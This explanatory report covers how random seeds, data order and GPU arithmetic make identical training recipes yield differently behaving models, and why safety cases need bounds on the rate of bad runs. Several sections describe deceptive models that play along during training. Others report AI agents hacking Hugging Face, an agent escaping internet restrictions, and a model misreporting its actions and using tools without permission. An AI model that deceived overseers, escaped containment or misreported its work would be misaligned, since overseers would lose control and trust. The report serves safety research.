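# Worst-case and typical outcomes of neural network training

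## What differs between two runs of the same training recipe

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by following a training recipe that developers specify (the network's architecture, the data, a measure of error, a method for reducing the error and that method's settings). Each execution of the recipe is called a training run and produces one trained model. Because each run involves many random choices, two runs of the same recipe produce different models. The two models usually get almost the same score on an ordinary test, but they can behave differently on inputs unlike the training data.

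Most research on training describes the typical run, meaning the average score or the behaviour that most runs share, but safety depends more on the unusual runs. A recipe might produce a well-behaved model 99 times out of 100, and once produce a model that scores just as well but has some harmful property. A developer who trains a large model once has only one result from which to judge how likely the recipe is to produce a harmful model.

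### Where chance enters a run

Nearly all recipes reduce the error by gradient descent. The loss, L(w), is one number for how wrong the network's answers on the training examples are when its weights are w. At each step the computer takes a small batch of examples, works out how steeply the loss on that batch changes with each weight, and shifts every weight a little way downhill:

w_new = w_old − η × g

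Here g is the gradient, the list of slopes, and η is the learning rate, a small number that the developer picks. The method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, because the batches are chosen at random. A run consists of many steps. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image classifier on 50,000 pictures in batches of 512. They went through the whole set 500 times, which took roughly 49,000 steps.

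The program draws the formula's starting w at random, often from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero. The order of the data then determines which examples make up the batch at each step, and therefore which g the computer calculates. Many recipes also alter the examples at random, for instance by flipping pictures left to right. Dropout, which is also common, switches off a random selection of the network's internal units at each step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them.

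In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by acting and receiving rewards, chance also affects the data. Many algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) lists this sampling as a source of variation, along with the initial weights. The model's early actions also influence which situations it meets later, so two runs may soon learn from different experience.

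A program's random choices come from a generator that starts from a number called the random seed. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the usual practice of setting one seed at the start of training. Researchers can also give each source of randomness its own seed, then fix some seeds and vary the rest. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that fixing separate seeds for initial weights, data order and image alterations produced the same network in every run.

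Fixing the random seed makes two runs identical only if the arithmetic also repeats exactly, and on graphics processors (GPUs) it often doesn't. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Because the GPU rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total. Summers and Dinneen measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. The seed doesn't control this variation, but developers can turn it off in the library they tested, which reduces speed by about 15%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that, with all other randomness removed, runs on ordinary processors were identical, while on GPUs the weights diverged within 100 steps. *Reproducibility* (2026), a page in the official documentation of the widely used training library PyTorch, also doesn't guarantee identical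 results across software releases or platforms, even with the same seed.

If s is everything random in a run, including hardware effects, and T is the recipe, then the trained model is T(s). T can produce different models as s varies, and the distribution of outcomes gives the probability of each. A single run is one draw from this distribution.

### Two rules that fit the same data

If every draw behaved the same way on every input, none of this would matter. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a small task that shows why the draws can differ. They trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fit all of the training data:

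- Equal count: the string has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: the counts are equal and, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones.

The string `(())` passes both rules and `(()` fails both. Half of the million training examples passed both rules and were labeled true, and the other half failed both and were labeled false. A string such as `())(` passes one rule and fails the other, because it has two of each symbol but closes a parenthesis that was never opened. Li and colleagues excluded all such strings from training and used a thousand of them as a separate test.

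All 270 models, from 18 recipes with 15 runs each, settled at 99% accuracy or better on an in-distribution test, which uses new inputs from the same source as the training data. They differed on an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs from a different source, here the strings on which the rules disagree. Some of the differences came from settings such as the number of layers. For two- and three-layer networks, the seed also influenced which rule a model followed.

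Training is underspecified when several models that behave differently are equally good by the data and loss. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a whole training pipeline, which is underspecified when it could return many models with about the same error on fresh data from the training source. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar failure, in which the training data reward the wrong lesson. For example, a skin-cancer classifier can come to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. One would expect every run to share that fault, so a developer who finds it in one model learns something about the recipe. With underspecification, one model may have a fault that the next lacks.

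The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues uses a standard epidemic model instead of a neural network. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day and fit the early counts equally well. But each patient infects about 3 others in the first case and 1.4 in the second. By the model's equations, the share of the population infected at once then peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent and found that the starting value of D determined the forecast.

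The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of the weights w. A basin is a region of low loss in which any two points are joined by a path along which the loss stays low. Models that follow different rules can have equally low loss, and a run's starting weights and random steps determine where in the landscape it ends.

Basins also differ in shape. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) reuse the parentheses task and measure a basin's shape by how quickly the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as the tolerance for excess loss is reduced. Close to the bottom, halving the tolerance shrinks the volume by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A small λ means a flat basin, in which many changes to the weights do little harm, and a large λ means a sharp one. Theory predicts that an idealised Bayesian learner with plenty of data will prefer the flatter of two equally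 good solutions. Wang and Murfet present the idea that SGD shares this preference as a hypothesis, which has some support but has not been proved.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

People use the phrase "worst case" for at least three things in this area.

One kind of worst case is the input on which a single trained model fails most badly, whether an attacker or an unlucky user finds it. That input may cause little trouble for another model trained with the same recipe. D'Amour and colleagues showed this for a simple network with random, fixed first-layer weights and a trained second layer. For any one draw of the random weights, some small shift of all the inputs roughly triples the model's error. The same shift barely affects a model built from an independent draw, although the two models have indistinguishable error on ordinary data.

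"Worst case" can also refer to the worst part of a single finished model. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, uses the phrase this way in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), in a list of goals for understanding networks from the inside. He uses "best-case" transparency to mean picking one component and working out what it does, and "worst-case" transparency to mean answering a question about the entire model: "does X exist in the model anywhere?" A commenter found these names confusing and preferred "partial" and "comprehensive", which describe the distinction better.

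The remaining meaning of "worst case" is the worst run of a recipe, which matters when a developer wants assurance before training. This meaning can be combined with the others. If a run counts as bad when any part of its model has property X, then ruling out bad runs requires showing that no part of any model the recipe might produce has X.

### Inspecting a model and understanding its training

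Hubinger also separates two ways of learning about a model. Inspection takes the finished network and looks inside. Training process transparency means understanding when and why a property arose during training. His example is a sudden change that occurs in the training of essentially all transformer language models, as they form components that continue a repeated pattern (having seen "A B" earlier, they follow a new "A" with "B"). He adds a more demanding goal, tools that stay accurate even after developers train a model to satisfy them. The eight levels of his list fit into a grid:

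| | Some parts of the model | All parts, model not deceptive | All parts, model deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect the finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Understand its training | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Tools survive training against them | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

Here, a model counts as "deceptive" only if it looks well-behaved because it understands that it is in training and is playing along. Hubinger gives such models a single level that covers both inspection and training, because he suspects that they can be understood only through their training. A deceptive model could adopt a simple policy, such as behaving well until something very strange happens, and hide it from an inspector without knowing how its own weights encode it. A developer who watched all of training with good enough tools might catch the model planning how to hide.

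Hubinger presents this as a suspicion. A commenter pointed out that the reasoning, if sound, shows that understanding training would be sufficient, not that it is necessary. The objection seems right, but the narrower claim still matters for the worst run. Someone who knows what causes a property to appear in training can say something about runs that have not happened yet, while inspecting one model, however thoroughly, establishes only whether that model has the property.

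Another comment on the post asked what happens to the list as models grow tenfold or more, or as new architectures and learning algorithms replace the old ones. The commenter suggested that researchers might make quick progress with small image classifiers and then find that it helps little with language models. The commenter's tentative answer was that nobody knows how well this kind of understanding transfers. In this report's terms, a new architecture is a new recipe, with a new distribution of outcomes.

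### Why the strict worst case is uninformative

A guarantee that no run will be bad is too much to expect of most training recipes.

Some weights fit the training data perfectly but still give a poor model. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found such weights by training networks first on altered copies of the training images with random labels, then on the original images with the correct labels. One standard network trained this way reached 100% accuracy on the training images but only 56% on test images, compared with 85% from an ordinary random start. A run can also begin at a bad solution and stay there. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) points out that plain SGD never moves from a point of zero training loss, because every batch gives a zero gradient.

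Now suppose that the recipe draws its initial weights from a Gaussian. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region of weight space but none to a single exact point, so the argument needs a small region around the bad start. When the loss is smooth, a fixed number of gradient steps takes nearby starting weights to nearby final weights. If the harmful property also survives tiny changes to the weights, every start in some small region around the bad one leads to a bad run, so the probability of a bad run is above zero. The strict worst case is therefore bad for careful and careless recipes alike, and can't help anyone choose between them.

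This argument has gaps. Liu and colleagues used a library default that draws weights uniformly from a bounded range, so training can never start outside that range. They also found that better recipes recover from the bad starts they had constructed. With weight penalties and randomly altered images, the same network reached 94.2% accuracy from the bad start and 94.7% from a random one. A recipe with no bad starts is therefore conceivable, but establishing that would take a proof covering every start, and recovery from one kind of bad start is far weaker evidence.

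The larger problem with the strict worst case is that it ignores how likely a bad run is. Suppose one recipe produces a bad run only if each of 1,000 weights starts within a slice of its range that has probability one tenth. The chance of that is 10^−1000, so it will never happen in practice. Another recipe might go wrong once in fifty runs. Only the second risk matters in practice, but the strict worst case doesn't distinguish between the recipes because both have a positive probability of a bad run.

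The useful quantity is the tail probability p, the chance that a run of the recipe produces a bad model. If B is the set of models with the harmful property, then p = Pr[T(s) ∈ B], and a safety claim takes the form p < ε for some stated ε. How small ε has to be depends on the harm and on how often developers use the recipe. Over k runs, the chance of at least one bad model is at most k × p, so a recipe with p = 1 in 10,000 has up to a 1% chance of producing at least one bad model in a hundred runs. The claim holds only for that exact recipe. A developer who changes the dropout rate, or draws the initial weights from a different distribution, needs to bound p again.

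## Why a prediction about the average run does not make a safety argument

Engineers usually argue that something is safe by making a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably safe" allows some risk. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, and applies this standard to training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) as well as to releasing it.

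A developer might try to rest a safety case on the average run: this recipe usually gives a well-behaved model, so the next model will be well-behaved. The argument against doing so has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer normally deploys the model from one run, in many copies, and every copy has the same faults.
2. The average over runs can look good even when a small share of runs is bad.
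3. Ordinary tests may not tell a bad model from a good one.
4. So a good average and a good test score don't establish that the deployed model is safe enough.

A small chance of a bad training run matters more when every customer gets a copy of the same model. Suppose that a training recipe produces a bad model once in a hundred runs and that a million customers use the result. If the developer trained a separate model for each customer, about 10,000 customers would get a bad one. In practice the developer trains one model and copies it, so there is a 99% chance that nobody gets a bad model and a 1% chance that everybody does. The expected number of bad copies is 10,000 either way, but with a single copied model there may be no good copies to limit the damage or check the bad ones. A large group of AI agents has already gone wrong together. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over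 safety concerns*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, describes how hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while working on a cybersecurity test. The agents also shared a task, so the episode isn't evidence that one unlucky training run was to blame.

An average of ordinary test scores is no help if bad models score as well as good ones. An average of the harm itself is more useful. Let H be the share of tasks on which a model does something harmful, and let μ be the mean of H over all runs of the recipe. A standard result, Markov's inequality, then limits the tail:

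Pr[H ≥ t] ≤ μ / t

If μ is 0.1%, and a run counts as bad when H is 10% or more, then at most 1% of runs are bad. But μ is hard to find. If 1% of runs are bad, a sample of ten runs will contain no bad run about 90% of the time, and its average will then look excellent. The developer also has to measure H in the situations where the harm would occur. An ordinary test can miss these situations, as it did in the parentheses experiment.

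The argument depends on runs differing in the harmful property. If every run of a recipe had that property, or none did, thoroughly examining one run would show whether the rest had it, and the average outcome would be as informative as the worst ones.

### Small risks over many runs

Suppose that 50 frontier runs each have an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance that all 50 are good is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of at least one bad run is about 39.5%. To keep that chance below 1%, the chance of each run being bad would have to be about 1 in 5,000 or less.

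Real runs are not fully independent, because developers use many of the same methods. Suppose instead that all 50 runs use the same method, and that there is a 1% chance it has a fault that ruins every run. The chance of at least one bad run is then only 1%, but in that case all 50 runs are bad. The real risk is probably a mixture of independent and shared failures, and the independent calculation is a reasonable guide only to the part that comes from chance within each run.

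Some proposals would have developers make safety arguments repeatedly. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a proposal from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set limit on capability. A form of argument that is wrong 1% of the time may look strong at the first limit, but the chance of at least one error grows with each use.

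### The objection that a developer can test the model it has

A developer deploys only one model, which it can examine at length, and the other models it might have trained will never harm anybody. On this view, the developer needs good tests and can ignore p.

Bayes' rule shows how far this is right. Let m be the probability that a bad model passes the developer's tests, and g the probability that a good one does. A fraction pm of all runs are bad and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)g are good and pass. Among the models that pass, the fraction that are bad is therefore

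P(bad | passed) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)g)

Take p = 1%, m = 10% and g = 1, so that the tests miss one bad model in ten and never reject a good one. The result is 0.001 / 0.991, or about 0.1%. If m = 1, every bad model passes, and the probability stays at 1% however many tests the developer ran. The table gives the chance that a passing model is bad for other values, again with g = 1:

| | m = 100% | m = 10% | m = 1% |
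|---|---|---|---|
| p = 10% | 10% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| p = 1% | 1% | 0.10% | 0.010% |
| p = 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.010% | 0.0010% |

Reducing p tenfold has almost the same effect as reducing m tenfold. The reason is clearer when the formula gives odds instead of probabilities:

odds that a passing model is bad = p / (1 − p) × m / g

We get the first factor from knowing the training recipe and the second from examining the model, and we multiply them. The value of a test depends on the ratio m/g, so making the test stricter doesn't help unless that ratio changes. For example, a test that rejects half of the good models and half of the bad ones does not change the odds.

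If m is zero, the objection succeeds completely, because no bad model would ever pass and p would affect only how many models the developer had to train before one passed. The dispute is therefore about how close to zero m can get and how anyone would know.

Even a perfect test of the finished model could not prevent harm done during training. During reinforcement learning, a model's actions can affect the outside world if the developer's barriers fail. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to InfoCom, this happened during a training task. Mint reports that many of the known security incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never meant to release.

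A developer therefore needs some idea of p before a large run begins. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and evaluations to gather evidence of alignment (that a model acts as its developers intend), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). But a smaller run uses a different recipe, so the developer also needs some reason to think that its results carry over to the large run.

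### How often a bad model would pass

There is good reason to expect m to be high for the most serious faults. Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, calls the central difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". A developer can't safely give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to see whether the model takes it, so the developer has to test on safe inputs and infer how the model will act on dangerous ones. If the inference is wrong, there may be no second attempt.

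Some informative tests are also impossible for now. Carlsmith's examples include testing how a model would behave if someone had cured cancer or factored RSA-2048, a very large number that cryptographers use as a benchmark. In other cases the developer can run the test but can't judge the result, because the model's actions are too complicated to follow. A model might also work against the tests. Hubinger suggests that a deceptive model could behave well until something very strange happens. As models become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test. A model good enough at hacking, for instance, may be dangerous to run on an ordinary network.

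Carlsmith also makes a strong case for testing. A developer can quickly try a model on a huge range of safe inputs. If the model does something worrying, the developer can vary the inputs until the cause is clear, and can repeat the tests throughout training. Psychologists cannot test people this way. Carlsmith thinks AI systems may soon undergo far more behavioural testing than we demand of the humans we trust most. AI systems also need to act safely only on the dangerous inputs they will actually meet, which are far fewer than all possible inputs.

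He points out that he is confident his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had the chance. The comparison is fair, but his confidence seems to rest partly on knowing how rarely people in general kill their friends. In the formula, that is knowledge of p, and a developer knows much less about p for a new recipe.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, and that the company's existing evaluations had not captured these failures. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what it had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. So m was not close to zero for these faults. OpenAI could still recover because the failures were small enough to learn from, which Carlsmith's argument rules out for a catastrophe.

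Also, m is an average over different kinds of bad model. Suppose that 1% of runs are bad. In 90% of these, the model has an obvious fault that the tests miss only 1% of the time. In the other 10%, it has a fault that the tests can't detect. The average m is then about 11%, and a passing model has about a 0.11% chance of being bad. More than 90% of that risk comes from the undetectable fault. Perfecting the tests for the obvious fault would only reduce the total to 0.10%, whereas changing the recipe to halve the probability of the undetectable fault would reduce it to about 0.06%. A bound on p is therefore most valuable for the faults that tests are worst at finding. For the same reason, adding a second test may achieve little. Two tests that each miss 10% of bad models together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if both miss the same models.

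Researchers can estimate m by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether another team finds it. Hubinger recommends such "auditing games" in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* because the searchers must look for a property anywhere in the model. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, so the estimate is rough.

### Training again until a model passes

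A developer whose model fails can train another with a new seed, and continue until one passes. This doesn't give bad models more chances to get through, provided that the runs are independent and the developer deploys the first model to pass.

Each attempt passes with probability a = pm + (1 − p)g. The chance that the first pass comes on attempt j, and that this model is bad, is (1 − a)^(j−1) × pm. Adding this up over all j gives pm/a, which is the original formula. A developer who needs twenty attempts ends up with the same risk as one who succeeds at once, and only pays more for it. (This takes p, m and g as known. If they are uncertain, a long series of failures is a reason to think that p is higher than the developer believed.)

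The result changes when attempts share a starting point. Developers usually build large language models in stages. They pretrain a base model on text, then use reinforcement learning to shape how it acts. If the base model has a fault, every reinforcement learning run from it may inherit that fault. Suppose 1% of base models have such a fault. Each run from a faulty base passes the tests 10% of the time, and each run from a sound one passes half the time, so a single failure is only weak evidence of a fault. If the developer makes one attempt and it passes, the chance that the model is bad is about 0.2%. If the developer makes up to ten attempts from the same base, a faulty base has a 65% chance of producing a model that passes, and the chance that the accepted model is bad rises to about 0.65%.

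Tuning the recipe against the test can do more damage. Here the developer changes the data or the rewards until models stop failing, and each change creates a new recipe with its own p and m. Suppose that the original recipe has p = 10%, m = 10% and g = 1, and compare two changes that both appear to help:

| Recipe | p | m | Runs that pass | Passing models that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 10% | 91% | 1.1% |
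| Change removes most of the fault | 1% | 10% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| Change mostly hides the fault | 5% | 90% | 99.5% | 4.5% |

The training recipe with the highest pass rate is also the most dangerous. It produces half as many bad models as the original recipe, but the test now misses nearly all of them.

Hubinger writes that if a developer noticed a deceptive model by luck and then changed the training to prevent deception, there would be no reason to believe the deception was gone rather than merely undetectable. This is a little too strong, because a developer can keep some tests out of the tuning and use them only at the end. Passing those tests is some evidence of a real improvement, but it is weak evidence if they miss the same problems as the other tests.

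### GPT-6.1 Astra and faults that tests can find

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model it had planned to launch in October, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview carried by Mint. In internal tests the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was less honest about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so a developer who looked only at capability would have seen an improvement.

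This is good evidence for the objection. OpenAI didn't need to know how often its recipe goes wrong, because it examined the model, found a problem and held the model back. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites the same model as an example of the company holding one back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

But one would expect m to be low for this kind of fault, because the model misreported its work in situations that OpenAI could set up and check. This misreporting is not deception in Hubinger's sense, and finding it is little evidence of how often tests would catch a model that was behaving well only to pass them.

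Testing one model also can't establish whether its fault came from the recipe or from that particular run. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", which means giving up when a task is difficult. If pressure against laziness caused the overreach, most runs of the recipe would probably have the same fault. The distinction affects what OpenAI should do next. Thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company hopes to do further reinforcement learning on the same base model. That could remove a fault that arose during reinforcement learning, but it would not be an independent rerun.

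### When the typical run is already bad

Some would say it is too early to focus on rare runs. If most runs of current training recipes have serious faults, the typical run is the more urgent problem. In August 2026, Altman told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

The formula supports this view. With p = 50%, m = 10% and g = 1, a model that passes still has about a 9% chance of being bad. Improving the recipe until p is 1% reduces that chance about 90-fold, to 0.1%. Bad runs are common at the start, so the developer can measure much of this progress with a few runs, and it makes sense to fix the common faults first. The average stops being a useful guide later, when a handful of good runs is about equally likely whether p is 1% or 0.01%.

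It is also reasonable to accept some tail risk. An ordinary product with a 0.1% chance of causing $100 million of damage has an expected cost of $100,000, and its maker can insure against the loss or pay compensation. thezvi applies this reasoning to accidents during training, where some expected damage is acceptable if it is well within OpenAI's ability to pay and OpenAI does pay. The reasoning may not hold if the damage has no limit. The worst outcomes may leave nobody to compensate, in which case the acceptable ε has to be far lower. People disagree mostly about which kind of damage a given model could do, and much less about the arithmetic.

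A developer can also limit the damage from a bad run, without changing p or m, by containing the systems it trains. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI writes that it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it depends heavily on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and on cutting the training systems off from the live internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly test these barriers by trying to break out. However, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone are not enough.

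### What OpenAI wants developers to argue before a run continues

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on the same day that it confirmed the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. The paper calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and accepts that the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard to match. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

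Several of the measures should reduce p. OpenAI wants developers to analyse earlier runs, review training tasks by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the automated graders to penalise cheating. Other measures should keep m low. Developers would track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds at which this awareness blocks further progress. They would also hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders. Otherwise training could reward reasoning that only looks harmless, and monitors that read the reasoning would miss more bad behaviour. Sandboxes, and monitoring that can pause a run automatically, would limit the damage. Senior leaders would have to approve the run, and the documentation would include dissenting views and describe the remaining risk.

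The measures that The Indian Express and thezvi list don't include a numerical bound on p. A careful review of the data and graders gives reasons to expect a good run, but it doesn't establish how often the recipe would produce a bad one. The list includes "worst-case stress tests" under the heading of measuring alignment, so these probably look for the worst behaviour of a given model rather than the worst run.

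OpenAI's requirement applies before *continuing* a run, so a developer can use evidence from the run so far. The relevant probability is the chance that this run ends badly given that evidence, and it may be higher or lower than p. Near misses are part of the evidence. thezvi objects that the guidelines don't appear to count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident when a safeguard stops it. This is a good objection, because a blocked attempt shows both that the containment worked and that the model may be bad.

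In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose work is to complement its safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine:

- Training did not incentivise models to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
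- Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The claims about evaluations, internal use and detectable reasoning are about the models OpenAI has and how likely its checks are to miss a bad one. The claim about incentives is the closest to a claim about p, since a faulty incentive would affect every run of the recipe. But the parentheses task suggests that a run can also go wrong by chance, without a faulty incentive.

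## How differently identical recipes behave on unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues designed the parentheses task to be ambiguous, so it is not very surprising that chance sometimes determined which rule a network followed. Several groups have tested whether ordinary training data, which are messier, contain enough awkward cases to push every run towards the same rule. They repeated one recipe on everyday language, images and recorded speech. In many cases the runs match closely on the ordinary test but differ widely on unfamiliar inputs.

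### A hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Each began as BERT, a language model that Google had already trained on a large amount of text. The researchers added a small untrained layer to output the answer, then trained the whole network further, which is called fine-tuning. The training data came from MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The 100 runs differed only in the starting weights of the added layer and the order of the training data.

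On new MNLI pairs, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average, and all 100 were wrong on the same 526 of the 9,815 pairs.

The differences appeared on HANS, a test set for detecting shortcuts. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from any other sentence that contains all of its words. This correctly predicts that "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him", but wrongly predicts that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer". A model that always used the shortcut would score 0% on swaps like the second example, and a model that guessed would score 50%. The 100 models scored from 0% to 66.2% on these swaps, with a mean of 19%.

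HANS contains five kinds of sentence pair on which the word-overlap shortcut fails:

| Kind of pair | Example (the second does not follow) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. / The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
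| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. / The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. / The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. / The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passives. A developer who tested any one of them would have found this fault and could safely have assumed that the other 99 shared it. For the other four kinds, one model's score is a poor guide to another's.

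However, no run learned the grammar well. Even the best scores in the table are only modestly above guessing, so chance affected only how badly a model failed. The spread was concentrated in one of HANS's six broad categories, which combines the five rows above. Scores in that category ranged from 5% to 55%, while the models were reasonably consistent on the other five.

Earlier experiments had found similar spreads on artificial tasks. In one from 2018, described by McCoy and colleagues, Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks to replace symbols in a sequence. All 50 scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on the most variable of the unfamiliar tests their scores ranged from close to 0% to over 90%. The BERT result matters more for practice because nobody had designed MNLI to be ambiguous.

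### Stress tests in medicine and other fields

HANS is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues call a stress test, in which researchers choose inputs to check a specific claim about how a model behaves. Their paper uses three kinds:

- A stratified test compares groups within an ordinary test set, such as people with different skin types.
- A shifted test takes its inputs from a changed source, for example by adding noise to images or using a different measuring instrument.
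- A contrastive test alters a single input and checks whether the output changes only when it should.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" stress-tested production-grade deep learning systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, along with a simpler model in medical genomics. Each experiment changed an arbitrary detail of training, such as the random seed, that made no difference to the ordinary test score. Every application showed signs of underspecification, meaning that models with equivalent scores behaved differently under the stress tests, with effects on robustness and fairness.

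The variation in stress-test scores between models is the evidence for underspecification. A low average score would not have been enough, because every run might share the same fault, as with the ink marks in the skin-cancer example.

A stress test can only detect a difference that somebody thought to look for. Twenty runs that behave alike on every available test may still behave differently on an input unlike any in those tests. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't guarantee. This is sensible, but it requires the developer to list those behaviours and construct suitable inputs, which is difficult for the most serious faults.

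### Initial weights, data order and smaller accidents

The BERT experiment varied the initial weights and the data order together, so it can't show which of them mattered. Two later studies kept the initial weights fixed.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to decide whether two objects in a picture were the same. One recipe trained a transformer on random closed outlines, or "squiggles", and tested it on three unfamiliar kinds of image. Median accuracy across five runs was 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects, but one of the five runs did much worse on all three. Another recipe trained a different kind of network on handwritten characters, and two of its five runs did much worse on all three sets of images that were unfamiliar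 to that network.

These two recipes had the best typical results for their kinds of network, and were also the only ones whose runs split into two groups on every unfamiliar set. The paper's main table gives medians, and a median of five hardly changes if one run is terrible. A footnote mentions the bad runs, and an appendix plots every run. Five runs are far too few to estimate the rate of bad runs, since one bad run in five is compatible with a true probability anywhere from under 1% to about 70%.

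Because each model started from the same pretrained weights, Tartaglini and colleagues attribute the differences to how the data was batched. They conclude that the order of the examples helps determine whether a model learns the general rule. Their results show that changing the order is enough to change the outcome, but not that some orders are better for learning the rule, because another small disturbance might have had the same effect.

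The gap between the two kinds of test is wider in the more recent speech study. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-recognition model, Granite-Speech-2B, on 460 hours of read English. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Across six seeds, the error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on new recordings from the training collection, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a different collection. A developer who chose the seed with the lowest error rate on the first set of recordings would have chosen the one with the highest on Common Voice.

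All six runs began with identical weights, so the seed could affect only data order and dropout. Ginjala and colleagues reran four of the seeds without dropout. At least 78% of the spread remained on each of the four fairness measures they checked, so dropout is not the main cause. The main cause is probably data order, but rounding may account for some of the spread because they did not force the GPUs to repeat their arithmetic exactly.

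The study also shows how a single run can give a false sense of precision. On a dataset that records speakers' ethnicities, the error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds. The usual 95% interval, calculated from the test recordings for one model, was only 1.76 points wide. That interval covers the uncertainty in measuring one model's error rate but not the variation between models trained from different seeds.

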